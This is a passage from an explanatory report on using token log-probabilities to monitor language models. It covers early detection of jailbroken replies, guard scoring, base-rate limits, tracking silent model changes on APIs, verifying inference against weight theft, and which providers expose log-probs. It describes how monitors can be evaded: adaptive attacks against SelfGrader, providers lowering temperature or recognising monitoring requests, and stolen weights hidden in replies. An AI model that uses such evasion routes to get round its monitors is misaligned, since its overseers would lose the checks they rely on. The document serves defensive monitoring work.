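When the harmless prompts were in attack format, the rule stopped 46.0% of the replies. A stricter version also requires the margin before the first token to be below 6.3, a sign that the prompt itself is suspicious. It reduced false stops to 12.6%, but lowered the share of successful attacks by only 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5. On Mistral, it still stopped 44.4% of the harmless replies. Few ordinary users write prompts that look like an optimised suffix, but harmless role-play and long templates are common, and those users would notice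 when a reply is stopped. Reasoning models would also need a different rule, because their first five tokens begin a chain of thought rather than an answer.

### The same replies as text and as activations

Searching the same 720 replies for refusal keywords did nearly as well as using the logits, with an AUROC of 0.748 and a confidence interval that overlaps with that of the crossing time. Differences between models and attacks also raise these pooled figures. When Park and colleagues averaged the AUROCs from within each of the twelve combinations of model and attack, keywords scored 0.702, the crossing time 0.679 and the five-token margin 0.717. The margin's main advantage is that it is available after only five tokens.

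Learned word lists did much better on complete replies. Lists drawn from the replies reached an AUROC of 0.936 on Llama and 0.996 on all models together, in a larger pool of replies. However, the lists included words specific to the subjects of particular requests, such as "phishing", and their average AUROC fell to about 0.65 on attacks or models not used to build them.

Activations were more informative on three of the four models. The table compares the margin with a logistic regression on activations from the middle of the network:

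| Method | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, first five tokens | 0.883 | 0.574 | 0.634 | 0.683 | 0.694 |
| Activations, first five tokens | 0.855 | 0.730 | 0.796 | 0.829 | 0.803 |
| Margin, whole reply | 0.943 | 0.551 | 0.684 | 0.796 | 0.744 |
| Activations, whole reply | 0.779 | 0.733 | 0.842 | 0.804 | 0.790 |

Part of the gap may come from training. The regression learned its weights from labelled examples, while the margin used word lists the researchers chose by hand. When they trained a classifier on 13 features of the margin, the pooled AUROC rose to 0.826. The fixed lists worked worst on Qwen, whose activations clearly contained information that the lists missed.

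### Uncertainty during harmful replies

A monitor can do without word lists and measure how spread out the probabilities are. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, calculated the entropy of the next-token distribution at every position and averaged it over the reply. They did this for 1,000 jailbreak attempts on each of four open models. Refusals had lower entropy than harmful replies in all four:

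| Model | Safe replies | Harmful replies | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.83 |

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training, which drills a model on a small number of refusal phrases until it produces them almost automatically. Harmful replies have no such stock wording. If entropy followed bell curves of equal width for safe and harmful replies, the last column would correspond to AUROCs between about 0.66 and 0.76, similar to the five-token margin.

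These figures compare harmful replies only with refusals, but a live monitor also has to distinguish harmful replies from ordinary helpful ones. A poem or a list of holiday ideas can continue in many ways at each step, so its entropy is probably high too. A fixed threshold would also not work across models, since safe replies from the smaller Qwen model had nearly as much entropy as harmful replies from the larger one.

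The researchers used entropy as a training reward, not to flag harm while a reply was being written. They trained each model to prefer the replies it was most certain of. Llama-3.1-8B then resisted 99.1% of jailbreak attempts, up from 84.3%. This supports the idea that the model's most confident replies to such prompts are usually refusals, but it is weaker evidence that entropy can identify harmful replies in ordinary traffic.

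### Predicting how the reply will end

The first five tokens of a reply rarely determine whether it will be harmful. The same opening can lead to a warning or to harmful instructions when the rest is sampled several times, so it makes sense to estimate the share of continuations that are harmful. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to predict this share directly.

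To create the training data, the researchers had a model write the first 5 to 15 tokens of a reply, then sampled 16 continuations from that point. A judge model labelled each finished reply as safe or unsafe. The target for each opening was the fraction labelled unsafe, so 4 unsafe replies out of 16 gave a target of 0.25. Sixteen samples give a rough target, and using 128 instead changed 3.6% of the safe-or-unsafe decisions.

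ProbGuard receives the user's prompt and the 50 likeliest tokens at each step of the opening, with their probabilities. A language model normally converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. ProbGuard instead takes the average of the 50 embeddings, weighted by probability:

z = Σ pⱼeⱼ

If the watched model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, the guard receives a point between the two words' embeddings, slightly closer to "Sure". This input is nearly the same whichever word the sampler draws. Because the probabilities refer to readable tokens, a guard trained on one model's output can also work on another's.

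The team tested three watched models on three sets of prompts. They measured the Brier score, using the share of harmful continuations as the outcome. ProbGuard beat all 13 existing methods in all nine combinations. But those methods had never learned to predict this share, so the most informative comparison is with a guard that had the same training and read only the written tokens. The table shows Brier scores on the PKU prompts, where the last two columns are from guards trained on Qwen's output alone:

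| Watched model | Best existing method | Same training, text | Same training, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1151 | 0.0159 | 0.0141 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.0881 | 0.0286 | 0.0227 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.0101 | 0.0055 | 0.0043 |

On Qwen, switching to the new training target reduced the error by 0.0992, and adding probabilities reduced it by another 0.0018. The probabilities helped most on Llama, which was not included in the guard's training. The text version had lower expected calibration error on Qwen and Gemma. An operator with access only to text could therefore get most of the benefit by training a guard on sampled continuations.

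A guard trained the same way on Qwen's activations did worse than both, with a Brier score of 0.0886, and could not be applied to the other two models. Park and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen. The two studies used different probes, different targets and different generations of Qwen, so neither shows whether activations or output work better in general.

Huang and colleagues also ran six types of jailbreak attack on Qwen3-8B, with 200 harmful requests each, and had every guard decide after ten tokens. Nine of the 1,200 attacks succeeded with ProbGuard in place, compared with 29 for Llama Guard 3 and about 550 with no guard. They did not include the text-trained version in this test. They also did not report how often the guards stopped replies to harmless requests in this test, which matters because a guard can block most attacks by stopping almost everything.

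ProbGuard took 36.4 seconds to check 1,000 openings, or about 0.04 seconds each. A version built on a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 12.8 seconds and let through 34 of the 1,200 attacks.

### A guard's verdict as a score

The second design leaves the watched model alone and uses a separate guard model, which typically reads a conversation and writes "safe" or "unsafe". Suppose the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30 for one request and 0.02 for another. Under greedy decoding, it writes "safe" both times, because the written verdict in effect has a fixed threshold of 0.5. The probabilities show that the guard was much less sure about the first request, and they let the operator choose a different threshold. A chemistry service might block everything above 0.2, while a fiction site might block only what scores above 0.9.

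Repeated sampling could approximate this score, but it would take many samples for thresholds close to 0 or 1. If the guard reasons before it answers, its verdict will usually have a probability near 0 or 1, so adjusting the threshold will have little effect unless the operator averages the probability over several chains of thought.

Some guards name a category of harm instead of writing "unsafe", so a monitor has to add the probabilities of all the harm categories. If a guard assigns "safe" 0.40, "violence" 0.25, "weapons" 0.20 and "fraud" 0.15, the most likely single answer is "safe", but the total probability of harm is 0.60. A monitor that read only the written label would let this request through.

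A risk stated in words can be a better estimate than the probability of a verdict. Huang and colleagues included both among their 13 existing methods, using P(True) for the probability. The risk stated in words had the lower Brier score in all nine combinations. The gap was sometimes wide, as on Gemma with the PKU prompts, where it scored 0.038 and P(True) scored 0.263. A guard's probability is useful as a risk estimate only if training or examples have given the scale a meaning.

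### Grading a request from 0 to 100

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) supplies that meaning with examples in the prompt. To screen a request before the model replies, it asks a model, usually the one it is protecting, to score the request from 0 to 100 for how malicious it is and, separately, for how benign it is. The examples are requests with their scores already filled in, from cake recipes to blackmail. SelfGrader then computes the average score implied by the probabilities of the 20 most likely number tokens, without having the model write a score.

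Suppose the probabilities for the malicious mark are 0.5 for 20, 0.2 for 60 and 0.3 for 90. The average is 10 + 12 + 27 = 49. For the benign mark, they are 0.6 for 30 and 0.4 for 60, which gives 42. SelfGrader reverses the second scale and averages the two:

score = (49 + (100 − 42)) / 2 = 53.5

The method blocks requests that score above 50, so it would block this one. If the model had written its most likely marks, 20 and 30, the same formula would have given 45 and the request would have passed.

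Zhang and colleagues tested SelfGrader on Llama-3-8B with six sets of attack prompts and four sets of harmless ones. One of the harmless sets, OR-Bench, consists of requests that look dangerous but aren't. The other guards in the table read the same prompts and give written verdicts:

| Guard | Attack prompts let through | Harmless prompts blocked | OR-Bench prompts blocked | Seconds per prompt |
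|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.05% | 1.44% | 5.4% | 0.71 |
| WildGuard | 39.02% | 1.46% | 3.1% | 4.77 |
| SelfDefend | 29.63% | 2.39% | 8.8% | 5.35 |
| GuardReasoner | 24.13% | 2.77% | 9.6% | 11.90 |
| SelfGrader | 2.51% | 1.92% | 6.3% | 0.77 |

SelfGrader let through far fewer attacks than the others at a similar rate of false alarms. It needed only 640 MB of extra memory, compared with 15 to 23 GB for the rest, because it reused a model that was already loaded. The difference in harm is smaller than the difference in the first column, because even with no guard only 9.98% of the attack prompts got a harmful reply, compared with 9.20% with Llama Guard and 0.11% with SelfGrader.

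The examples in the prompt explain much of the result. Without them, SelfGrader let through 70.27% of attack prompts, about as many as Llama Guard. Without the question about benignness, it blocked 29.26% of harmless prompts. The published ablations vary the examples, the questions and the scale, but never replace the probabilities with the mark the model would have written, so they don't show how much the probabilities contributed. In the comparison, the other guards also lacked an adjustable threshold on the probability of "unsafe", which might have improved their results.

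One setting, the number of number tokens to keep, also appears to have been tuned on the test prompts. With 20 tokens kept, 1.3% of the manual jailbreaks got through, compared with between 7.5% and 8.5% when 10, 40, 60, 80 or 100 were kept. The researchers cite these results as the reason for choosing 20. On new prompts, the rate could plausibly be closer to 8%.

The score's reliability depends on the model that produces it. On Vicuna-13B, an older model, SelfGrader let through 18.5% of attacks overall and 55.2% of manual jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks, which change in response to feedback, were also harder to block. Across three of them on Llama-3-8B, SelfGrader let through an average of 8.33% of prompts, compared with 61% for Llama Guard, and the most effective attack got 20% past SelfGrader. Another attack, aimed at SelfGrader itself, failed completely, but it only tried to raise the probability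 of a single mark. An attacker who knew the method could target the combined score instead.

Reading probabilities doesn't protect against a badly chosen threshold either. In the same tests, QGuard, which bases its score on the tokens "yes" and "no" across several safety questions, blocked every harmless prompt as well as every attack.

### One harmful request in 10,000

Test sets usually contain a large share of harmful prompts, while real traffic contains few. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a guard catches 90% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 would be harmful. The guard would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be false, with about 100 false alarms for every harmful request. At SelfGrader's average false-alarm rate of 1.92% on Llama, that number would rise to about 190.

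For half of all alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. Few published tests could detect a rate that low. On Qwen2.5-7B, SelfGrader blocked none of 2,119 harmless prompts. By the rule of three (3/n), the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%, which would mean 14 false alarms for every harmful request. Ruling out a rate above 0.009% would take around 33,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

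An adjustable score is most useful here because the operator can raise the threshold until the number of alarms is manageable. Raising it also means missing more harmful requests, and the AUROC gives little idea of how many. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.78 catches about 11% of harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches half of them at the same rate, but only about 8% at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

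A threshold chosen on a test set can also be badly wrong for live traffic. Huang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the F1 score, which balances missed harm against false alarms on the test data. When harmful cases are common in that data, a few extra false alarms barely change the score, so the threshold may be much too low for traffic in which harm is rare.

Using two detectors in sequence is easier than building one that is nearly perfect. Huang and colleagues cite work that uses activation probes as a first filter for monitors that need more computation, and a token-probability score could fill the same role. In the example above, the first detector would pass about 10,100 of the million requests to the second. If the second also caught 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, 81 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain. This assumes that the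 two detectors' mistakes are unrelated. If both misclassify harmless role-play as an attack, most of the 10,000 false alarms would also get through the second stage.

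## Can token probabilities show that a deployed model has changed?

A safety test applies to the version of a model that evaluators tested. Most customers use a model through an API on the provider's servers, where the same name may later refer to a different version. The provider may retrain the model, edit its system prompt (its hidden instructions) or store its weights at lower precision to save money, often without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

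Rerunning a full set of safety tests every hour would cost too much. Checking log-probs is much cheaper, because most changes to a model slightly shift its probabilities for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to safety.

### One letter, one token

The method of Chauvin and colleagues, logprob tracking, sends the single letter "x", requests one token and records the log-probs of the likeliest tokens. In their experiments, each test compared ten of these readings from one time with ten from another. For each token i, the analyst averages the log-prob over the earlier readings (aᵢ) and the later ones (bᵢ), then computes the average gap over all m tokens that appeared:

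S = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

If a token is missing from a reading because it fell outside the top few, the method gives it the lowest log-probability in that reading, since its true value can't be higher.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain S. It pools the 20 readings, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recomputes S. If only 1% of the random splits give an S as large as the original, the model or the system running it has probably changed.

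Longer prompts hardly help. Going from one or two tokens to 33 raised the AUROC by only about 0.01.

### Why identical requests return different log-probs

Token probabilities from an unchanged model also differ between readings, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A model's logits come from very long sums, so the order of addition affects them slightly.

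The order in which a processor adds numbers depends on what else the server is doing. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the order may change with the batch size. Successive requests may also go to different kinds of hardware. In models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, the other requests in the batch can affect which sub-networks a token uses.

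In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran identical prompts 50 times on four open models and four types of processor. For about 90% of the tokens they tracked, the probability varied by less than 0.01%, but for about 1% the range reached 5%. Larger batches increased the variation, while the model and the processor made little difference. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly varied.

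The softmax formula explains this pattern. Suppose there are two possible tokens and rounding raises the first one's logit by 0.1. If its probability was 0.5, it becomes 0.525, but 0.99 only becomes 0.991 and 0.01 only becomes 0.011. In the last case, the log-prob still rises by almost 0.1. The log-probs of unlikely tokens can therefore be noisy even when their probabilities look stable.

Averaging repeated readings reduces this noise. Suppose an update lowers the top token's probability from 0.90 to 0.88, which lowers its log-prob by 0.022. If single readings vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, one reading before the update and one after aren't enough to establish the change. With ten readings on each side, the standard error of the difference is 0.009, and the shift is 2.5 times that error.

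This update would be hard to detect from the generated text. Greedy decoding would return the same token before and after the update, and someone counting sampled tokens would need about 2,000 replies from each version to detect the difference at two standard errors.

### How small a change the method detects

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting weights or adding random noise to them, each at several strengths. They applied it to five open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared logprob tracking with two tests that use only text. One measures accuracy on 100 algebra questions, and the other, model equality testing, compares 50-token replies to 25 prompts.

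| Method | AUROC | Annual cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

At GPT-4.1's prices, logprob tracking is 1,000 to 2,400 times cheaper than the other two methods. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten new readings takes ten hours. Logprob tracking's lead over the algebra test in average AUROC is within the margin of error, but it was much better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the algebra test needed about 6% and model equality testing about 50%. It could also detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation.

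The main exception was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. All three methods had trouble detecting the changes it made. One LoRA step moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step.

### Changes on live services

The team also sent "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, meaning particular models at particular providers. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated hourly, would raise around 440 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. The team therefore used a much stricter rule, which compared each day's 24 readings with the next day's and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7,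 so this rule would almost certainly miss a single step of fine-tuning.

It still flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them on open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of the 37. The researchers had contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm was probably trivial, because the token strings changed while the probabilities stayed the same.

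The method also needs log-probs, which providers can withdraw. At the time, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned them.

### Detecting changes from text alone

A text-only test can be nearly as sensitive as one that uses token probabilities, if it uses the right prompts. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At a very low temperature, even a tiny change in the model can make one of them much more likely than the other. If the two logits move apart by 0.05, the leading token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.51 at a temperature of 1, but to 0.993 at a temperature of 0.01.

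The method finds these prompts, called border inputs, by sending very short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. Rounding helps because it creates ties between tokens, and the output can then vary among the tied tokens. The method found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. It then records 50 replies to each of five border inputs, and each later check collects three more replies per prompt and compares them with the recorded ones.

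On an extended version of TinyChange, this method reached an AUROC of 0.90, close to that of logprob tracking, for $2.20 a year. The best earlier text test scored 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. The border inputs scored 0.87 at detecting a single step of fine-tuning. The method costs more than logprob tracking mostly because it sends 15 requests an hour instead of one.

In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the method detected eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. None of the 37 earlier alarms had confirmation this strong.

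Ordinary replies are enough to detect cruder substitutions. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten gateways, which resell access to many companies' models. They asked 55 questions five times each and trained classifiers to recognise models by features such as correct answers and the length of reasoning steps. The classifiers identified 97% of replies from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5, but only 48%, 35% and 13% of replies from three of the nine gateways that offered the model. This strongly suggests substitution, although a gateway could also lower its figure by altering the prompts or settings.

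### Recomputing the probabilities with a trusted copy

Comparing an endpoint with its own past can't show that it served the right model to begin with. Inference verification addresses this problem. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as confirming that a text came from a specific model running correctly. In forced scoring, the verifier feeds the served tokens to a trusted copy of the model and reads their probabilities, which is several times faster than generating the reply.

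The simplest test runs the returned tokens through a trusted copy of the model and averages their negative log-probabilities, a quantity called cross-entropy. If another model wrote the reply, the tokens will usually be less likely under the trusted copy, and the average will be too high. But a dishonest provider can lower the temperature, which favours likely tokens and brings the average back down. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tried this tactic with a compressed Llama 3.1 8B and found that the cross-entropy test did little better than guessing.

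A test called Token-DiFR also checks the random choice of each token. Many inference programs, including vLLM, choose a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total. A number called the seed determines these random numbers, so a verifier with the same seed can work out which token should have been chosen. Suppose "blue" has a logit of 2.0 and a random number of 0.1, while "red" has a logit of 1.8 and a random number of 0.5. The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the correct token is "red". If the provider served "blue", the score is the gap between the totals, 0.2. Rounding might explain a gap that small, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious.

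More than 98% of tokens match exactly when the provider is honest, but more than 95% often match with minor faults as well. The verifier therefore has to average the scores over many tokens. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested:

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
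| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Working memory stored in 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The temperature fault was hard to detect because runs without the fault varied about as much across different processors. Cross-entropy did detect it, since a higher temperature makes the served tokens less likely. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several tests in parallel. Cross-entropy doesn't need the seed, but it needs 5 to 10 times as many samples as the seed-based test to detect compressed weights.

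Checking the generated text can also catch faults that log-probs may miss. If an API reports raw log-probs, a fault confined to the sampler doesn't change them. In 2025, a bug at Anthropic kept the most likely tokens from being sampled and went unnoticed for weeks.

### What verification assumes

The verifier must have the model's weights and know exactly how the provider samples. Outsiders can therefore check open-weight models, but only the developer, or someone it trusts with the weights, can check a closed one. At temperature 0, the verifier doesn't need the random seed because the correct token is always the most likely one. However, a dishonest provider could run the correct model for requests at temperature 0 and a different model for all others.

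Karvonen and colleagues audited five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's output was close to that of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older template for formatting conversations. That probably explains much of the difference, so their divergence doesn't show that they served a worse model.

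Rinberg and colleagues apply the test inside a developer's own data centre, against an attacker who has taken over a server and hides stolen weights in ordinary replies. A separate machine rechecks a random sample of the traffic. This works only if that machine and the logs are secure and the attacker can't predict which replies it will check. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers estimate that an attacker avoiding detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, which would extend a theft from about a day to more than 200 days.

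Providers can also supply evidence beyond the text. Karvonen and colleagues found that a compressed record of activations revealed the use of 4-bit weights within two tokens. Such a record shows that the model could have processed the reply, but not that the model sampled it. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reruns selected requests at full precision inside a protected area of a processor and compares the logits. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports 96.02% accuracy at detecting attacks, compared with 82.59% for an earlier activation-based method, but does not prove that the whole computation was correct.

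### A changed model is not necessarily less safe

None of these methods measures safety. A fix for a new jailbreak, a move to different processors and a hidden backdoor can all trigger the same alarm. The size of the shift is also a poor guide to safety, because the probabilities after the prompt "x" don't show how the model now answers a dangerous request. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) makes the same distinction for cryptographic proofs, where evidence of which computation ran does not establish its quality.

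The absence of an alarm is also limited evidence that nothing has changed. A provider could recognise the monitoring requests and answer them with the old model, or send different kinds of question to different models. A change that only makes replies shorter may leave the first token's probabilities unchanged, and a safety filter outside the model can change without affecting them.

An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the original safety tests. The 37 suspected changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year, so an evaluator who followed this rule would repeat the tests on each endpoint about once a year.

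## Why are log-probabilities hard to give to monitors?

Most of the methods described so far work best with token probabilities, but most of the newest commercial models don't return them. A model computes these probabilities whenever it generates text, so a developer monitoring its own model already has them, and the obstacles to using them are engineering and cost. Outsiders face the same obstacles and also depend on the provider to share the probabilities. Providers have reasons to keep them secret, since log-probabilities can help a competitor copy a model or an attacker get past its safeguards.

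### What a full record would cost

A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and two bytes per logit produces 400 kB of logits for every token it writes. The table compares this with smaller records, assuming four bytes for each log-prob and four more for each alternative token's ID.

| Record | Per token | Per 1,000-token reply | Per million replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200,000 logits | 400 kB | 400 MB | 400 TB |
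| Final activations, 8,192 numbers | 16 kB | 16 MB | 16 TB |
| Top 20 log-probs | 160 bytes | 160 kB | 160 GB |
| Log-prob of the written token | 4 bytes | 4 kB | 4 GB |

A service that writes a million replies a day, each about 1,000 tokens long, could store a day's top 20 log-probabilities for each token on one ordinary disk, but the full logits would fill hundreds of disks. If each reply also had a 20,000-token chain of thought, the storage needed would be about 20 times larger.

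The network's last step computes the logits by multiplying a few thousand activations by a fixed matrix. A developer can therefore save only the activations, as in the second row, and recompute all 200,000 logits later if it keeps the matrix. The activations take up about a twenty-fifth of the space that the logits would.

Moving the data is also a problem. Normally only the chosen tokens leave the processor. At 50 tokens a second, one reply generates 20 MB of logits per second, and a server writing 200 replies at once generates 4 GB per second. A monitor can avoid this traffic by computing what it needs on the processor and discarding the rest. The 47 compliance and refusal phrases that Park and colleagues tracked would take 188 bytes per generated token if each phrase were a single token. But the developer has to choose the phrases in advance, and an investigator can't later recover the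 probability of any other phrase from the log.

Alternatively, the developer can save only the text and run forced scoring when something looks wrong. This takes one extra pass through the model for each suspicious reply and none for the others. The developer must keep the exact version of the model and the whole context, including hidden instructions and any documents the system retrieved. The recomputed values will differ slightly from the originals because of rounding.

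Log-probs also need the same privacy protection as the conversation. The most likely token at each position is usually the one the model wrote, so someone who obtained the top-20 log could reconstruct most of a reply. OpenAI offers some customers zero data retention, and keeping a log of their token probabilities would violate that commitment almost as badly as keeping the text.

These difficulties wouldn't stop a large developer from giving log-probabilities to monitors. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes classifiers for cyber and biological misuse that run while GPT-5.6 models write and sometimes pause a reply for several seconds. OpenAI's systems also check GPT-6 Astra for misalignment asynchronously, without delaying the reply. The guide doesn't specify whether these monitors use token probabilities, but a system that can pause for several seconds could certainly find time to read twenty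 numbers per token.

### Speculative decoding and structured output

Serving software uses optimizations that make it less obvious which probability to record. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one at a time. If the draft model gives a proposed token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the software accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model does.

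Suppose the draft model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, while the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The draft model proposes "Sure" 60% of the time and the software accepts half of those proposals, so "Sure" appears in 30% of replies, matching the large model's probability. Logging the draft model's 0.6 would overstate the chance of compliance by a factor of two. The large model computes the correct value when it checks the proposals, but engineers have to record it at that step, separately for every token in a batch that may contain both accepted and rejected proposals.

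Structured output can hide a likely refusal from a monitor. A developer can require a reply to follow a fixed format, such as a form with one field that must contain "approve" or "deny". The software then sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest. If the model's raw probabilities were 0.96 for the start of a refusal, 0.03 for "approve" and 0.01 for "deny", the rescaled ones are 0.75 for "approve" and 0.25 for "deny". A monitor given only the rescaled probabilities can predict how often the system will approve, but it can't detect that the model would nearly always have refused if the format had allowed it.

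Some APIs return no log-probs when the reply is in a fixed format. In the forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted a confidence score for classification labels asked GPT-5.1 for log-probs with reasoning switched off. The model returned nine values for a plain reply and an empty list for one in a fixed format, and GPT-5.2 did the same. The older GPT-4.1 returned log-probs in both cases. This is only one user's test, but operators who use a model as a classifier or guard usually want its verdict in a fixed format.

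### What providers return in October 2026

OpenAI provides log-probs only when a model doesn't reason before it answers. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove all log-prob fields from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI's two most capable models on general sale, don't have that setting, so developers can't get log-probs from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it. For the previous generation, *Using GPT-5.4* allows log-probs on GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. Requesting them raises an error on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning on, and on the original GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at any setting.

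Users' reports fit these rules when the reports are sorted by model. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had used log-probs to judge how reliable answers were lost access to them when they moved from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini. A respondent points out that OpenAI's reasoning models had lacked log-probs since o1-preview.

Reports about GPT-5.2 seem to contradict each other, because some users received log-probs and others only errors. A small survey in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* explains most of this. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all returned the log-prob of the written token. When the tester asked for two or more alternatives per position, only GPT-5.1 returned them, and the others failed with a server error. A later message in the thread reports that GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4-mini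 still failed. This looks like a fault that OpenAI was repairing, since a model that doesn't support log-probs normally returns a message saying so rather than a server error. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that GPT-4.1 nano returned 20 alternatives.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini and then withdrew them from newer models. When Gemini 1.5 was current, a user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached the daily limit on log-probability requests after three calls. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced official support on Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, with up to 20 alternatives per position (*Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). A user later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to reject requests that had worked until that day. Another user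 also lost log-probabilities on Gemini 2.5.

Gemini 2.5 seems to have lost log-probs only temporarily. In a later thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. J_Kvt was told that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them. Even for models that do, Pydantic, which publishes a programming library for AI services, lists log-probs as available only on Vertex AI and only for requests that don't stream. A monitor therefore gets the probabilities after the whole reply is finished, too late for a rule that stops a reply after five tokens. A user in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* found no log-prob settings at all in Google's newer interface.

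xAI's *Chat Completions* gives a maximum of 8 alternatives per position for older models and excludes Grok 4.20 and everything newer. Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, and Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-prob settings as ignored and the corresponding field in the response as always empty.

DeepSeek may have moved in the opposite direction, adding support for log-probs during reasoning. Apidog's *DeepSeek API* reproduces older DeepSeek documentation that lists log-probs among the settings its reasoning model did not support. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, which covers the V4 models, now lists only temperature, top-p and two repetition penalties as unsupported during reasoning. A programming library on pkg.go.dev also includes log-probs among DeepSeek's documented settings. These sources make support likely, but an operator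 should send a test request before relying on it.

| Models | Log-probs |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | No |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No |
| Gemini 3.X | No, according to Google's forum |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to a user |
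| Grok 4.20 and newer | No |
| Older Grok models | Up to 8 alternatives |
| DeepSeek V4 | Probably |

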